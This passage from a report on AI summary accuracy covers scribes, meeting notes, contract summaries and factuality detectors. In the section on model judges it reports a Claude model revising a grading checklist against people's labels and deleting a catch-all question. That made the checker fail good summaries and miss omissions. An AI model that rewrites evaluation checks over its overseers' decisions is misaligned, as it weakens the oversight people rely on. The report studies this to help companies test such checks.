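The vendors won approval anyway because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, against 30% for having a presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still passed. Supply Ontario asked bidders to describe how they guarded against bias, which could include mishearing accents, but it didn't ask for test results.

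Twelve of the 20 vendors got a drug wrong at least once, but that count can't be turned into an error rate. The vendors also produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but they could have run the recordings several times and sent the best result, so the real products may have been worse. On the other hand, the scribes are now old. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk replied that it wasn't news that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. However, Ontario's scribes didn't require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed them.

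For a company, the closest parallel is the wrong drug name, since a part number is just as easy to mishear and a mistake in it can be just as serious. Medical notes usually have a section for the treatment plan, and a model may invent treatments to fill it when the doctor proposed none. A "Next steps" heading in a meeting template could have the same effect, although no one has shown that it does. Buyers can run the same test, but they should play the recording to the product live.

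The social work evidence comes from 39 interviews that researchers conducted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* project, mostly with social workers who had used AI transcription tools. CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, reports that the interviews covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025. Most of the social workers liked the tools. In the transcript of a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care*, one of the researchers says that some halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there.

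Social workers caught serious errors in their AI-written notes, including garbled names and false reports that someone had suicidal thoughts (Parker, 2026, *Scribe and prejudice*). Some checked their notes for a few minutes and others for hours, and nobody could tell them how much checking was enough. The research didn't compare the notes with recordings, so it can't show how many errors the social workers missed. Parker suspects that a slight but steady gender bias across many summaries would be harder to notice than a plain mistake.

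Dumfries and Galloway council has a firmer rule. Staff must edit every note before they copy it into the case file, and from then on they are responsible for it. Line managers add another check. The council trained 1,100 people but left the tool optional, and about 300 use it regularly.

Social workers are probably better placed than most office staff to catch errors, because they were in the conversation, often with only a few other people, and have a professional duty to keep accurate records. In a company, too, the people who attended the meeting have to check the summary.

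### A procedure for the organiser

*OSynth* provides some experimental support for the first step below. The other steps address errors that the studies found, but the studies did not test them as a procedure. For a routine weekly catch-up, it may be enough to state the decisions aloud and check the owners and dates. For a call about prices, safety or staff, the organiser should follow all the steps.

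1. **Agree the names and terms beforehand.** Give the notetaker everyone's full name and the product names, part numbers and abbreviations that are likely to come up. For the supplier call, the list would include "Reyes", "Leeds order" and the connector's part number. A short list like this may provide much of the benefit that Porada and colleagues got from emails and slides, without opening anyone's mailbox to the software. People who share a room should join separately with headsets, or say their names when they speak.

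2. **State each decision aloud before moving on.** Include the owner, the date and any condition, and say so if there is no decision: "We haven't agreed the price. Lindt will ask finance, and we'll discuss it on Thursday the 12th." The repetition gives the software a second chance to hear the facts. For numbers that sound alike, say the digits as well, as in "fifty thousand, five zero".

3. **Keep the recording until the notes are approved.** The transcript isn't enough, because the error may be in the transcript. If the vendor deletes audio after a week, the approval has to come sooner. Three working days is reasonable for most meetings, and people still remember what they said.

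4. **Write down the main points before opening the summary.** Three or four lines from memory will do. Then look for them in the summary, paying special attention to topics from the middle of the meeting and to any warnings. This is the only step that would reliably reveal that the request about the March connectors is missing.

5. **Check every owner, date, amount and "not" against the recording.** Many notetakers link each point to a timestamp. Start listening about 30 seconds before it and continue a little past it, because a condition often comes just before or just after the number. The flawed summary of the supplier call needs about six clips, which takes a few minutes. If a point has no matching moment in the recording, delete it.

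6. **Have the participants correct the notes.** Send the draft only to people who were there, with the tasks at the top, and ask each person to confirm their own by a set date. If the notes give a task to someone who was absent, ask that person first and list it as a request until they agree. When two people remember a point differently, replay it. If the recording doesn't settle the matter, record both versions. Make the corrections in the original notes and replace any copies already in email or project software, or colleagues will go on working from the wrong version. Formal minutes, such as those of a board, also have legal requirements that this procedure doesn't cover.

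## Summarising contracts and legal forms

People who attended a meeting can correct the notes from memory, but memory matters much less with a signed contract, because a court settling a dispute will usually start from the exact words. A contract's clauses also depend on each other, so a model can paraphrase one clause well and still mislead the reader.

### How a good paraphrase gives the wrong answer

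Suppose the manufacturer's supply agreement with Reyes's firm contains this invented clause.

> 9.3 The Supplier shall replace Defective Goods free of charge within 30 days of receiving Notice, save that it need not replace Goods which the Buyer fitted after becoming aware of the Defect.

A summariser might turn it into "The supplier must replace faulty goods free of charge within 30 days of being told." This is fluent and correct for most faulty deliveries, but it leaves out the exception. The manufacturer still has 2,000 connectors from the March batch, and the production line is short of parts. A production manager who reads only the summary might fit them and expect free replacements for any that crack. Because Shah already knows about the cracks, the exception applies, and the manufacturer would lose its right to replacements if it fitted the connectors.

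The paraphrase also loses the definitions. Capital letters mark terms that the agreement defines elsewhere. If clause 1 defines "Notice" as a letter to the supplier's registered office, Shah's complaint on a video call has not started the 30 days. If "Defective Goods" are goods that fail the specification in Schedule 2, and Schedule 2 tolerates hairline cracks, some of the connectors may not count as defective. Lawyers therefore repeat a defined term word for word, but a model that varies its wording for readability may switch between "goods", "parts" and "products".

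Schedules, which are attachments with details such as prices and specifications, can override the clauses. Suppose Schedule 4 allows 60 days for imported parts and clause 2 gives the schedules priority. A summary that correctly copies 30 days from clause 9.3 is then wrong for an imported connector. Later amendments can cause the same error because they change a contract without replacing the original document. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) treats merging amendments into the main text as a separate task for the model.

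Verbs such as "shall" and "may" also matter, because "shall" normally creates a duty and "may" gives a choice. A supplier that "shall use reasonable endeavours to deliver by Friday" has promised to try, but a summary could easily turn this into a promise to deliver.

Some contracts have no single correct reading to summarise. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), which tests models on flawed contracts, links each type of flaw to a real American dispute. In one dispute, the contract gave a party "fifteen (30)" days to fix a breach, and a summary that picks either number hides the problem. In another, one agreement let an arbitrator decide who should hear a dispute, while a second agreement between the same parties sent disputes to the courts, so an accurate summary of either agreement alone would have misled its reader.

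Forms have a similar weakness, because an answer means little without the question and its instructions. A supplier's safety form might have "None" under "Incidents", but a note on the back might limit the question to injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days. A tick can also mean "no", as in "Tick if you do not hold insurance".

### Missing points are harder to spot than invented ones

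Companies rarely publish their contracts, so much of the evidence comes from court rulings and patents. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 models on Korean legal work, including checking summaries of court decisions. The models read each full decision and a ready-made summary, then answered yes or no to whether the summary was right. The researchers had put invented content into some of the summaries, such as a realistic but non-existent case number, and had removed legally essential points from others. Three attorneys checked the answers.

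On average, the models were right on 86% of the items about invented content but only 60% of those about omissions, barely better than the 58% they would have scored on omissions by always giving the more common answer. GPT-5.4, the strongest model overall, had a similar gap across all four tasks, scoring 93% on invented content and about 58% on omissions. Part of that gap comes from one harder task, choosing relevant precedents.

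One ruling concerned a mortgage contract signed by someone who lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. The Supreme Court held the contract void, rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, accepted a summary that gave the correct outcome but left out the Supreme Court's response to the lower court's reasoning, the evidence about capacity, and the point that the plaintiff's court filing remained valid. Someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

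A different model wrongly accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court, but that model answered yes to every item in the test, so its mistake reveals little about legal summaries. GPT-4o accepted a summary that argued for a different legal outcome from the one the court chose. A contract summary could go wrong in the same way by adding an opinion about whether a term is fair.

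The test had only 55 statements on omissions in summaries and 55 on invented content. The models had to answer in one word, with no room to reason, and many were small. Newer models that can reason through a ruling would probably do better. Even so, the gap is consistent with the clinical studies, in which summaries with no false statements still left out much of the record.

### Lost qualifiers

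An omission can be as short as a few words in the middle of a sentence. In a study in *Royal Society Open Science*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of medical papers with experts' summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original papers, so it is possible to shorten such texts without widening their claims. The comparison covered only GPT models and DeepSeek, all now old.

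The finding applies to contracts only by analogy. Widening a claim from some patients to all patients is similar to dropping "save that" from clause 9.3. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted summaries that put past results in the present tense, which hardly matters in a contract, and summaries that turned findings into recommendations. A contract summary could make this last error by turning "the Buyer may reject the batch" into advice to reject it. None of the study's rates can be used to estimate how often models drop exceptions from supply agreements.

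Prompts that asked for accuracy backfired in that study, so a company shouldn't rely on the word "accurate" in its instructions. It seems better to list what the summary must keep, such as every exception, condition, time limit and reference to another clause. This is an inference, so the company should test it on its own contracts.

### Patent summaries and a second draft

Patents resemble contracts more than medical papers do, because the wording of a patent's claims determines what its owner can stop others from doing. In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three master's students rated 180 summaries of 30 patents on communication and streaming technology. The summaries came from six models, the most modern of which was GPT-3.5.

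Three of the models mostly copied long phrases, which the students found hard to read. Others wrote accurate summaries that omitted key claims. LongT5 made the worst errors, turning "RIBS", a defined abbreviation for a way of synchronising radio equipment, into "bribs coordination". A current model is unlikely to make such an obvious error, but it may replace a defined term with a plausible substitute, which is much harder to notice.

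Nguyen and colleagues also had a model grade its own summaries from 1 to 5 and rewrite any that scored below 4 on clarity, accuracy, coverage or overall quality. Most summaries of patents, news and scientific papers already passed, so the average grades hardly changed. The accuracy grades of the weak patent summaries rose from 3 to 4, but there seem to have been only a handful. When people compared first and second drafts, they preferred the second for coverage 97% of the time and for accuracy 62% of the time. Redrafting therefore seems to restore missing points more reliably than it corrects wrong ones.

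This may not work on a long agreement, because the model has to identify what is missing before it can add it. In a separate test on government reports of about 27,000 words, the coverage grades from small open models were almost unrelated to those from people.

### Smallpdf's test of contradictions and citations

A summary can also hide mistakes in the contract itself, which are common. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) reports on research by Spellbook, which sells contract software and so benefits from a high figure.

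Turquay (2026), in *AI Document Summaries Look Reliable, Until You Check the Details*, describes a test by Smallpdf, which sells document software. Smallpdf wrote 40 business documents, ten of them contracts, and planted one flaw in each, such as a clause that contradicted an earlier one, a wrong subtotal, or a footnote that changed a figure in the text. It then uploaded them to the paid versions of four tools and asked each tool to summarise each document and list every fact in it.

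The tools missed the planted flaw 54% of the time on average. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, caught 85% of the flaws and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 62%, which implies an average of only about one in five for Copilot and ChatPDF. About one summary in six cited a section or page that did not exist. ChatGPT had the highest rate of false citations, with 79 out of 507, even though it caught the most flaws. Gemini's rate was 2%. Some of the false citations may come from the test itself, because one type of planted flaw was a reference to a missing section, which a tool could have copied faithfully. Turquay does not explain how Smallpdf counted such cases.

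A summary can be faithful to a contract without pointing out its contradictions. If clause 12 requires 30 days' notice and clause 31 requires 60, a summary that reports both is faithful even if it doesn't mention the conflict. Smallpdf's prompt asked for a summary and a list of facts but didn't ask the tools to look for mistakes, so the 54% is not an error rate for summaries. It is still a good reason not to treat a tidy summary as evidence that a contract is consistent. A company that wants to find conflicts should ask for them in a separate request.

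Smallpdf also compared the tools' consistency, but it reran only 12 of its 160 tests. That is probably three per tool, far too few to rank them.

In May 2026 Smallpdf surveyed 1,005 professionals, of whom 88% considered AI summaries at least somewhat accurate and 71% had acted on one without checking the original. The survey also found that 43% had caught an AI inventing a number, date or clause, and about one in eight of those had found out only after acting on it. The figures are self-reported, and the 71% would include someone who once trusted a summary of a holiday policy as well as someone who relies on summaries of contracts.

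### How lawyers compare

In a February 2025 report, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared four legal AI tools with lawyers. Law firms supplied 20 documents, each with a request for a summary and a list of the points a good answer should contain, 197 points in all. The lawyers received the work as if from an ordinary client, had two weeks to do it, and didn't know they were part of a study.

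| Who summarised | Expected points included |
|---|---|
| CoCounsel | 77% |
| Harvey Assistant | 72% |
| Oliver | 62% |
| Vincent AI | 59% |
| Lawyers | 50% |

Lawyers also leave out exceptions. In another part of the study, they were asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach. They correctly answered that it could, but didn't mention that the other side sometimes had a period to fix the breach first. All four tools mentioned it.

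The scores probably overstate the tools' performance. A model judge checked whether each expected point was present, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adding a false statement apparently would not have lowered a score, so the scores are closer to a measure of coverage than of accuracy. Vendors could also withdraw from a task before publication, as LexisNexis did from summarisation, and at least one vendor was a customer of Vals AI. Even the best tool left out nearly a quarter of the points. The lawyers and most of the tools summarised a rule of over 100 pages on reporting suspicious transactions without mentioning the $5,000 threshold above which the duty applies.

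Other comparisons are less informative. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), students often mistook Claude 3's one-page case summary for a person's work, but that result is about style. Thomson Reuters (2026) evaluated its own product, CoCounsel, and reported that experienced lawyers judged the newer system's work complete, accurate and usable. Although the company has an interest in the result, it is consistent with the independent evaluation.

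Many companies' contracts would go unread without AI summaries. A firm with 400 supplier agreements won't pay a lawyer to reread them all, but a summariser can list in an afternoon those that seem to renew automatically next quarter, and a lawyer can then read those. The tool will miss some, but the firm had no list before. This is much safer than asking the tool what the company may do under a particular agreement.

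### Extracting named clauses

For many legal questions, a reader can use exact quotations instead of a summary. Someone who wants to know about liability, termination or renewal can have an AI tool quote those clauses exactly, with their numbers. Ordinary software can then confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the contract, which is impossible with a paraphrase. The copying that Nguyen and colleagues' students disliked is an advantage here.

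A tool can quote a contract exactly and still miss relevant clauses. In the extraction part of the Vals AI study, every tool correctly copied an assignment clause, which governs whether a party can transfer the contract to someone else. But when asked for any text disclaiming warranties, no tool found all three such clauses in the contract. The tools also did worse when a contract didn't use a clause's usual name. One request was for "most favored nation" clauses, which promise a customer terms as good as anyone else's. The contract only promised access to staff "no less favorable" than other customers received. The lawyers and CoCounsel found that sentence, but the other three tools didn't.

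It therefore helps to describe what a clause does as well as name it, and to ask for every passage that qualifies it. For clause 9.3, a user might ask for "any term that limits, delays or removes the supplier's duty to replace faulty goods". For a form, the software should return each question with its instructions and answer.

*ContractEval* (2025) tested how well 19 models found contract clauses in 41 risk categories. Commercial models balanced correctness and effectiveness better, while open models tended to do well on only one of the two. A company that runs an open model on its own servers to protect confidential contracts may get less reliable results, though both kinds of model have improved since the study.

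### Comparing against a standard form

If the company has a standard contract, the software can list how a signed contract differs from it. Corbo describes a method that splits each standard clause into single ideas and finds the matching passages in the signed contract. A model then labels each idea as agreed, contradicted or missing, and quotes the evidence. Running the comparison in reverse finds terms that the other side has added. If the manufacturer's standard clause promised free replacement with no exceptions, the reverse comparison should flag everything after "save that" in clause 9.3.

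A comparison can also reveal missing protections, which a summary of the contract's contents is unlikely to mention. *Better Call CLAUSE* cites *Perini v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a construction contract had no clause excluding or limiting damages for indirect losses. The builder, whose fee was $600,000, had to pay the casino more than $14 million for lost profits.

The tools were weaker at changing clauses and explaining changes. Vals AI tested two of them on these tasks, and neither scored above 65%, while the lawyers scored 80%. The tools did well when given two clauses as plain text, but badly when they had to work out the changes from a formatted document with tracked edits. A company should therefore give them plain text. Vendors argue that specialised products are better at this work than general chatbots. LegalOn, which sells such a product, bases this claim on a test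 of 11 systems on 21 contract guidelines in *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026).

### A summary that lists what it leaves out

When readers need a summary, it can come with a list of what is missing. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) built a prototype that does this for depositions, the sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of pages (*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*). The software extracts the key facts with their page and line numbers and marks each one as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer can click on a fact to see the testimony and decides what to add.

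The prototype also checks whether the cited lines support each claim. In one example, a summary put the value of a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited testimony supported the amount but did not specify that the policy was life insurance, so the software flagged the citation as insufficient. A second screen compares two summaries of the same deposition and highlights facts that appear in only one.

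Farzi and colleagues demonstrated the idea on nine public transcripts with older Claude models. They have not tested it with lawyers, so there is no evidence yet that it saves time or catches more errors. Nextpoint, the company where Lewis works, supported the research. Because a model writes the list of facts, the method won't report a fact as missing if the model overlooked it.

Omissions are easier to catch in contracts, which usually have numbered clauses. Ordinary software can list every clause and schedule, and the summariser then has to mark each one as quoted, summarised or left out. This prevents a whole clause from being dropped unnoticed, but the summary of a clause can still omit an exception. For terms that decide who pays, the entry should quote any exception separately.

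| Part | Entry for clause 9.3 |
|---|---|
| Duty | "The Supplier shall replace Defective Goods free of charge within 30 days of receiving Notice" |
| Exception | "save that it need not replace Goods which the Buyer fitted after becoming aware of the Defect" |
| Defined terms | Defective Goods, Notice, Defect, Goods (clause 1) |
| Also depends on | Schedule 2 for the specification, Schedule 4 for imported parts |
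| Left out of this summary | Clauses 9.4 to 9.8 |

It takes longer to read than the one-sentence version, but the production manager would see the exception before anyone fitted a March connector.

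## Running automatic factuality checks before a summary is released

Testing a sample of summaries lets a company estimate how often they contain errors, but it won't stop a particular error, such as a wrong date in meeting notes, from reaching readers. To prevent that, software has to check every summary against its source before release.

The simplest check is an ordinary program, with no AI, that lists every number and date in the summary and searches the source for each. In the flawed summary of the supplier call, "30 days" and "the 24th" appear nowhere in the transcript, so this check finds two of the seven errors. It raises some false alarms, such as when the transcript has "three" and the summary has "3", or when the summary adds two figures together. It can't find an error whose words are all in the source, such as the claim that the coating caused the cracks, because that requires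 comparing meanings.

### Entailment and questions

An entailment model takes a passage and a statement and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. The three probabilities add up to 1. If the passage is "You'll have a full report by the 14th" and the statement is "The report will come by the 24th", a good model puts nearly all the probability on contradiction. If the passage is "Payment same as the Leeds order" and the statement is "Payment is due in 30 days", the most probable result should be "neither". Entailment models are small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, so a company can use one without sending records to another vendor.

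A system called QAGS took another approach in 2020. A model writes questions that the summary answers, such as "When will the supplier send the report?" It then answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the software compares the answers. Here the answer would be the 24th from the summary and the 14th from the source. "Who asked for shipments to stop?" would show that the summary names the wrong speaker, because the answer would be Reyes from the summary and Shah from the transcript.

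Checking a summary with questions works best for names, dates and amounts. The question "What is the new unit price?" gives £4.60 from both the transcript and the summary, so the check would miss the dropped condition. The same method can find omissions if the model writes its questions from the transcript instead of the summary. For example, "May the buyers fit the remaining March connectors?" can be answered from the transcript but not from the summary.

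### Checking the supplier summary by hand

Most current checkers split the summary into claims and test each one. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a five-step system of this kind.

1. A language model splits the summary into single claims, copying the wording so that it doesn't quietly correct a mistake.
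2. The software cuts the source into pieces at five sizes, from the whole text down to sixteenths, which makes 31 pieces at most.
3. An entailment model compares each claim with every piece. The software keeps the highest probability of support and the highest probability of contradiction, which may come from different pieces.
4. The claim's score is the support minus the contradiction.
5. If any claim scores zero or less, the software flags the summary. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores, subtracts it from 1, and flags the summary if the result is above 0.5.

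The table applies these steps to seven of the summary's claims. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Closest passage | Support | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price is £4.80 a unit | "stood at £4.80 a unit" | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| The supplier will lower it to £4.60 | "£4.60 if you commit to 50,000 a year" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Payment is due in 30 days | "Payment same as the Leeds order" | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
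| Lindt accepted the offer | "but finance hasn't seen it" | 0.20 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| The coating caused the cracks | "It isn't the coating" | 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.96 |
| The report will come by the 24th | "a full report by the 14th" | 0.02 | 0.96 | −0.94 |
| Reyes offered to stop shipments | "I want shipments from that line stopped" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Three claims have negative scores, so the software flags the summary. If someone corrects those three and each now scores 0.9, the geometric mean of the seven scores is 0.39 and the result is 0.61. The software still flags the summary, mainly because of the payment term. If correcting that too raises its score to 0.9, the result falls to 0.34 and the summary passes, even though it still attributes Shah's demand to Reyes and leaves out the 50,000 units and the connectors that nobody should fit.

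Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect, which splits each summary into claims and checks them with an entailment model, on news summaries. It caught between 96% and 100% of the bad summaries, although roughly four in ten of its flags were false. The same model caught only 52% when it judged each summary whole, because the correct statements around an error diluted it. The two versions also divided the source text differently, so splitting the summaries may not account for the whole gain.

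The system did much worse on *TofuEval*'s summaries of council meetings and broadcast interviews. The best version caught 94% of the bad summaries, but only 22% of the summaries it flagged were bad, partly because it flags a summary for a single contradiction. Pronouns also cause false contradictions when the software separates them from what they refer to. For example, "It isn't the coating" means little in a piece of transcript that doesn't mention the cracks. The researchers used small, compressed language models from 2024, and all the methods they tried did badly on these meetings, so a larger model would probably raise fewer false alarms.

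### Model judges and their checklists

A model judge is a large language model that receives the source, the summary and grading instructions. It can read a whole transcript at once, so it is better at working out what phrases like "it" and "that line" refer to. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* found that GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with 86% to 89% of human labels on two sets of news summaries. Only 18% of the summaries in the larger set were bad, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with 82% of the labels, which makes the models' results on that set less impressive than they sound. About half of the smaller set was bad, so the models' 86% and 88% agreement there is good.

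A judge model could favour summaries from its own model family. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* found no sign of this in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranked o3-mini above itself even though two other judges ranked Gemini first. Choosing a judge from a different vendor is still an easy precaution.

The instructions given to a model that checks summaries matter more than the choice of model, at least within one model family. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade 146 summaries of chats and meetings. People had labelled half of the summaries consistent with the source. The models either gave one overall verdict or answered a list of yes-or-no questions, in which case a summary passed only if every answer was yes.

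| Instructions | Consistent summaries passed | Inconsistent summaries caught |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Each added check increases the chance of wrongly failing a good summary. Ten checks that each independently fail 5% of good summaries would together pass only about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰), though no single check would appear faulty.

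Asgari and colleagues then tested a common way of improving a checklist, which is to ask a model to review it for gaps and ambiguity. They started with a checklist that a model had already adjusted to match human labels, and it passed 78.4% of 51 consistent summaries. It passed 54.9% after one round of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.8% after a second. Over the two rounds, the share of inconsistent summaries it caught rose only from 81.6% to 85.7%. The reviewed checklist therefore failed ten more good summaries and caught two more bad ones. In its notes, the model wrote that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit", but those clauses were there because people had accepted summaries that the judge had failed.

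All the judges and reviewers were Claude models, so other families might drift differently, but the remedy is the same for any model. A company should keep a set of its own summaries that people have marked good or bad and that weren't used to shape the checklist. After every change to the checklist, it should rerun the judge on them and record the share of good and of bad summaries it passes. In this study, a regression test on the original 46 summaries let the harmful second round through because it showed a loss of only one good summary. Limiting the model to deleting and merging checks did less damage, but the share of good summaries passed still fell to 70.6%.

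### How well detectors work

Studies often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good summaries passed. Guessing scores 50%. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 750 summaries by ten models from 2024, each checked by at least two annotators. The summaries were of news and encyclopedia passages on which existing detectors had disagreed. The best detector, which used GPT-4o to check one claim at a time, scored 62%, and most of the others scored close to 50%. These results are now dated, and they understate how well the detectors would do on ordinary summaries, because the researchers left out the easy cases. People found the cases hard too, and annotators working alone sometimes agreed no more than would be expected by chance.

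FaithJudge, a 2025 method, shows a judge model the errors people marked in other summaries of the same article. With o3-mini as the judge, it reached 84% on this material, against 68.8% for the best detector without such examples. It caught 322 of 396 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones. The researchers had removed the borderline cases, so the 84% isn't comparable with the 62%.

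FaithJudge needs marked examples from the same source, so it can't check a summary of a supplier call that ended ten minutes ago. But it works well for retesting summaries after the vendor changes the model. A company that has already marked 30 summaries by hand can give those marks to the judge model and have it grade the new summaries of the same records.

Goswami and Kurra (2025) built *HALT-RAG*, a detector that needs no examples from the same source. It combines two entailment models with simple measures such as length and shared words, and a small classifier turns these into a probability that the summary is bad. On summaries from the public test set HaluEval, it caught 85% of the bad ones, and 71% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that half of the test summaries were bad and that the detector wrongly flagged about a third of the good ones. It reads the source in separate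 windows of 320 tokens (about 240 words), so it can miss an error when a price is in one window and its condition is in the next.

Some detectors work without the source document. They run the same prompt several times and flag disagreement between the answers, or flag low confidence in the model's word choices. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested 13 such methods at the bank BNY. One of their test sets had 171 summaries of synthetic financial passages, in which they planted similar company names and nearby figures.

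Each method's score is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad summary a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For summaries by GPT-5.4, the best method scored 0.750. The standard method, which groups ten answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are, scored 0.492. In 99% of the cases with errors in this set, all ten answers fell into a single group. A model that confuses two similar names seems to confuse them the same way each time. The method that scored 0.750 for GPT-5.4 scored only 0.468 for GPT-4.1 mini, so a company couldn't rely on it after changing models.

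These methods are meant for questions where no trusted source exists. A company summarising its own records always has the source, so it should choose a checker that reads it. A buyer can ask the vendor whether a product's "confidence score" comes from checking the summary against the source.

### Finding what the summary leaves out

Checks that start from the summary's claims cannot detect omissions, because a missing point gives them nothing to test. To find omissions, the checker has to read the whole source, decide which points belong in a summary, and then look for each one. Choosing the points is the hard part, because it depends on what the reader needs. Omissions may also be more common than unsupported statements. *OmitEHR* cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient charts in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements.

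In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made 80 pairs of summaries from public meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair were the same except that one left out a reason, qualification, quantity or similar fact. Existing checkers, adapted to small open models, had AUROC scores between 0.50 and 0.64 at telling them apart.

The new method changes a fact in the source and uses a language model to measure how much less likely the summary becomes. If someone changed 50,000 units to 40,000 in the supplier transcript, a summary that mentions 50,000 would become much less likely. Changing the condition would hardly affect the likelihood of a summary that leaves it out. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, but someone has to name the fact first, which is most of the work. The score also fell to about 0.6 after the researchers adjusted for harmless rephrasing of the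 source, so part of the signal came from wording.

*OmitEHR* learns what matters in a hospital stay from summaries written by clinicians. Its training data covered 5,000 stays at one medical centre, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5 mini marked which of those sentences the clinicians' summaries reflected, and a smaller model learned to predict those choices. For a new stay, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in a summary, and a large language model then checks which of them the AI summary doesn't cover. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

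Two clinicians reviewed suggestions from the trained model and from a similar system that used GPT-5 mini to judge importance. At least one of them confirmed 56% of the trained model's suggestions, compared with 33% of the other system's. The study didn't measure how many omissions both systems missed. It also didn't mix in any sentences known to be unimportant, so the clinicians may have been too willing to agree with the suggestions.

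A business version would need thousands of sources of one type, each paired with a summary that a person wrote. Some companies have these, such as support calls with the agents' notes or contracts with summaries by the legal team. Meetings are harder, because a company usually has the old minutes but no transcript. The summaries should date from before staff began using AI to write them, or the model will learn the AI's omissions. The company has to confirm that it may reuse the records this way. The model will also learn people's bad habits, so if past minutes of supplier calls rarely recorded safety warnings, it will learn to treat such warnings as unimportant.

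Most companies will do better with a short written list of what matters in each type of record, based on the questions they used to measure their error rate. For each item, the judge checks whether the source contains it and whether the summary does. If the list includes safety instructions, this would catch the missing request about the March connectors.

A checklist can't cover a point that nobody foresaw, so it should end with an open question about whether anything else important is missing or wrong. When Asgari and colleagues graded security reports, a question like this caught all 12 reports that omitted a problem the original checklist hadn't anticipated. Claude Opus then reviewed the checklist and deleted the question in nearly every version, in one case because it was "vague". The catch rate fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another. The source documents were short inventories, and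 an open question will probably do less well on an hour of conversation.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a week's summaries contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. The detector catches 70% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

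Only 35 of the 130 flags, or 27%, point to real errors. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones 19 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. The check misses 15 of the 50 errors, but it still helps, because the error rate among the claims it doesn't flag is 1.7%, compared with 5% among all claims.

The share of correct flags depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same detector would raise 106 flags, of which 7 would be correct. A detector's flags are therefore less reliable when the summariser is better. HALT-RAG's flags were correct 71% of the time when half the summaries were bad, but this would drop to about 12% if 5% were bad. A buyer who sees a precision figure in a brochure should ask what share of the test material contained errors.

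False alarms also add up within a summary. If a summary has 20 claims, all supported, and the detector has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A product that blocked every flagged summary would block nearly all summaries of this length, and staff would soon find a way around it.

### Setting the threshold

A detector usually gives each claim a suspicion score, and the company chooses the score above which the software flags a claim. The company can run the detector on the claims it marked by hand when it measured its error rate, and count the errors caught and the false alarms at several thresholds. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two are invented but typical of how the numbers change. Each flag takes three minutes to check.

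| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Checking time | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 19 | 2 hours | 30 |
| Middle | 35 | 95 | 6.5 hours | 15 |
| Low | 45 | 190 | 11.75 hours | 5 |

Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 15 more errors and takes about 4.5 more hours, or 18 minutes per error. Going from the middle to the low one takes about 31 minutes per extra error, so the low threshold is worth using only where a missed error would waste more than half an hour of someone's time. A wrong price or part number can easily waste that much, but a misspelt name in the minutes of a weekly catch-up won't. A single threshold will be wrong for most content, so the company should set a low one for amounts, dates, conditions and safety instructions and a high one for the rest.

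The time staff have for checking also limits how low the threshold can be. If they have four hours a week, a low threshold will flag more than they can check. For this reason, Pawar and colleagues recommend using representative data to choose both the method and the threshold. On their financial summaries, allowing more false alarms helped catch hardly any more errors.

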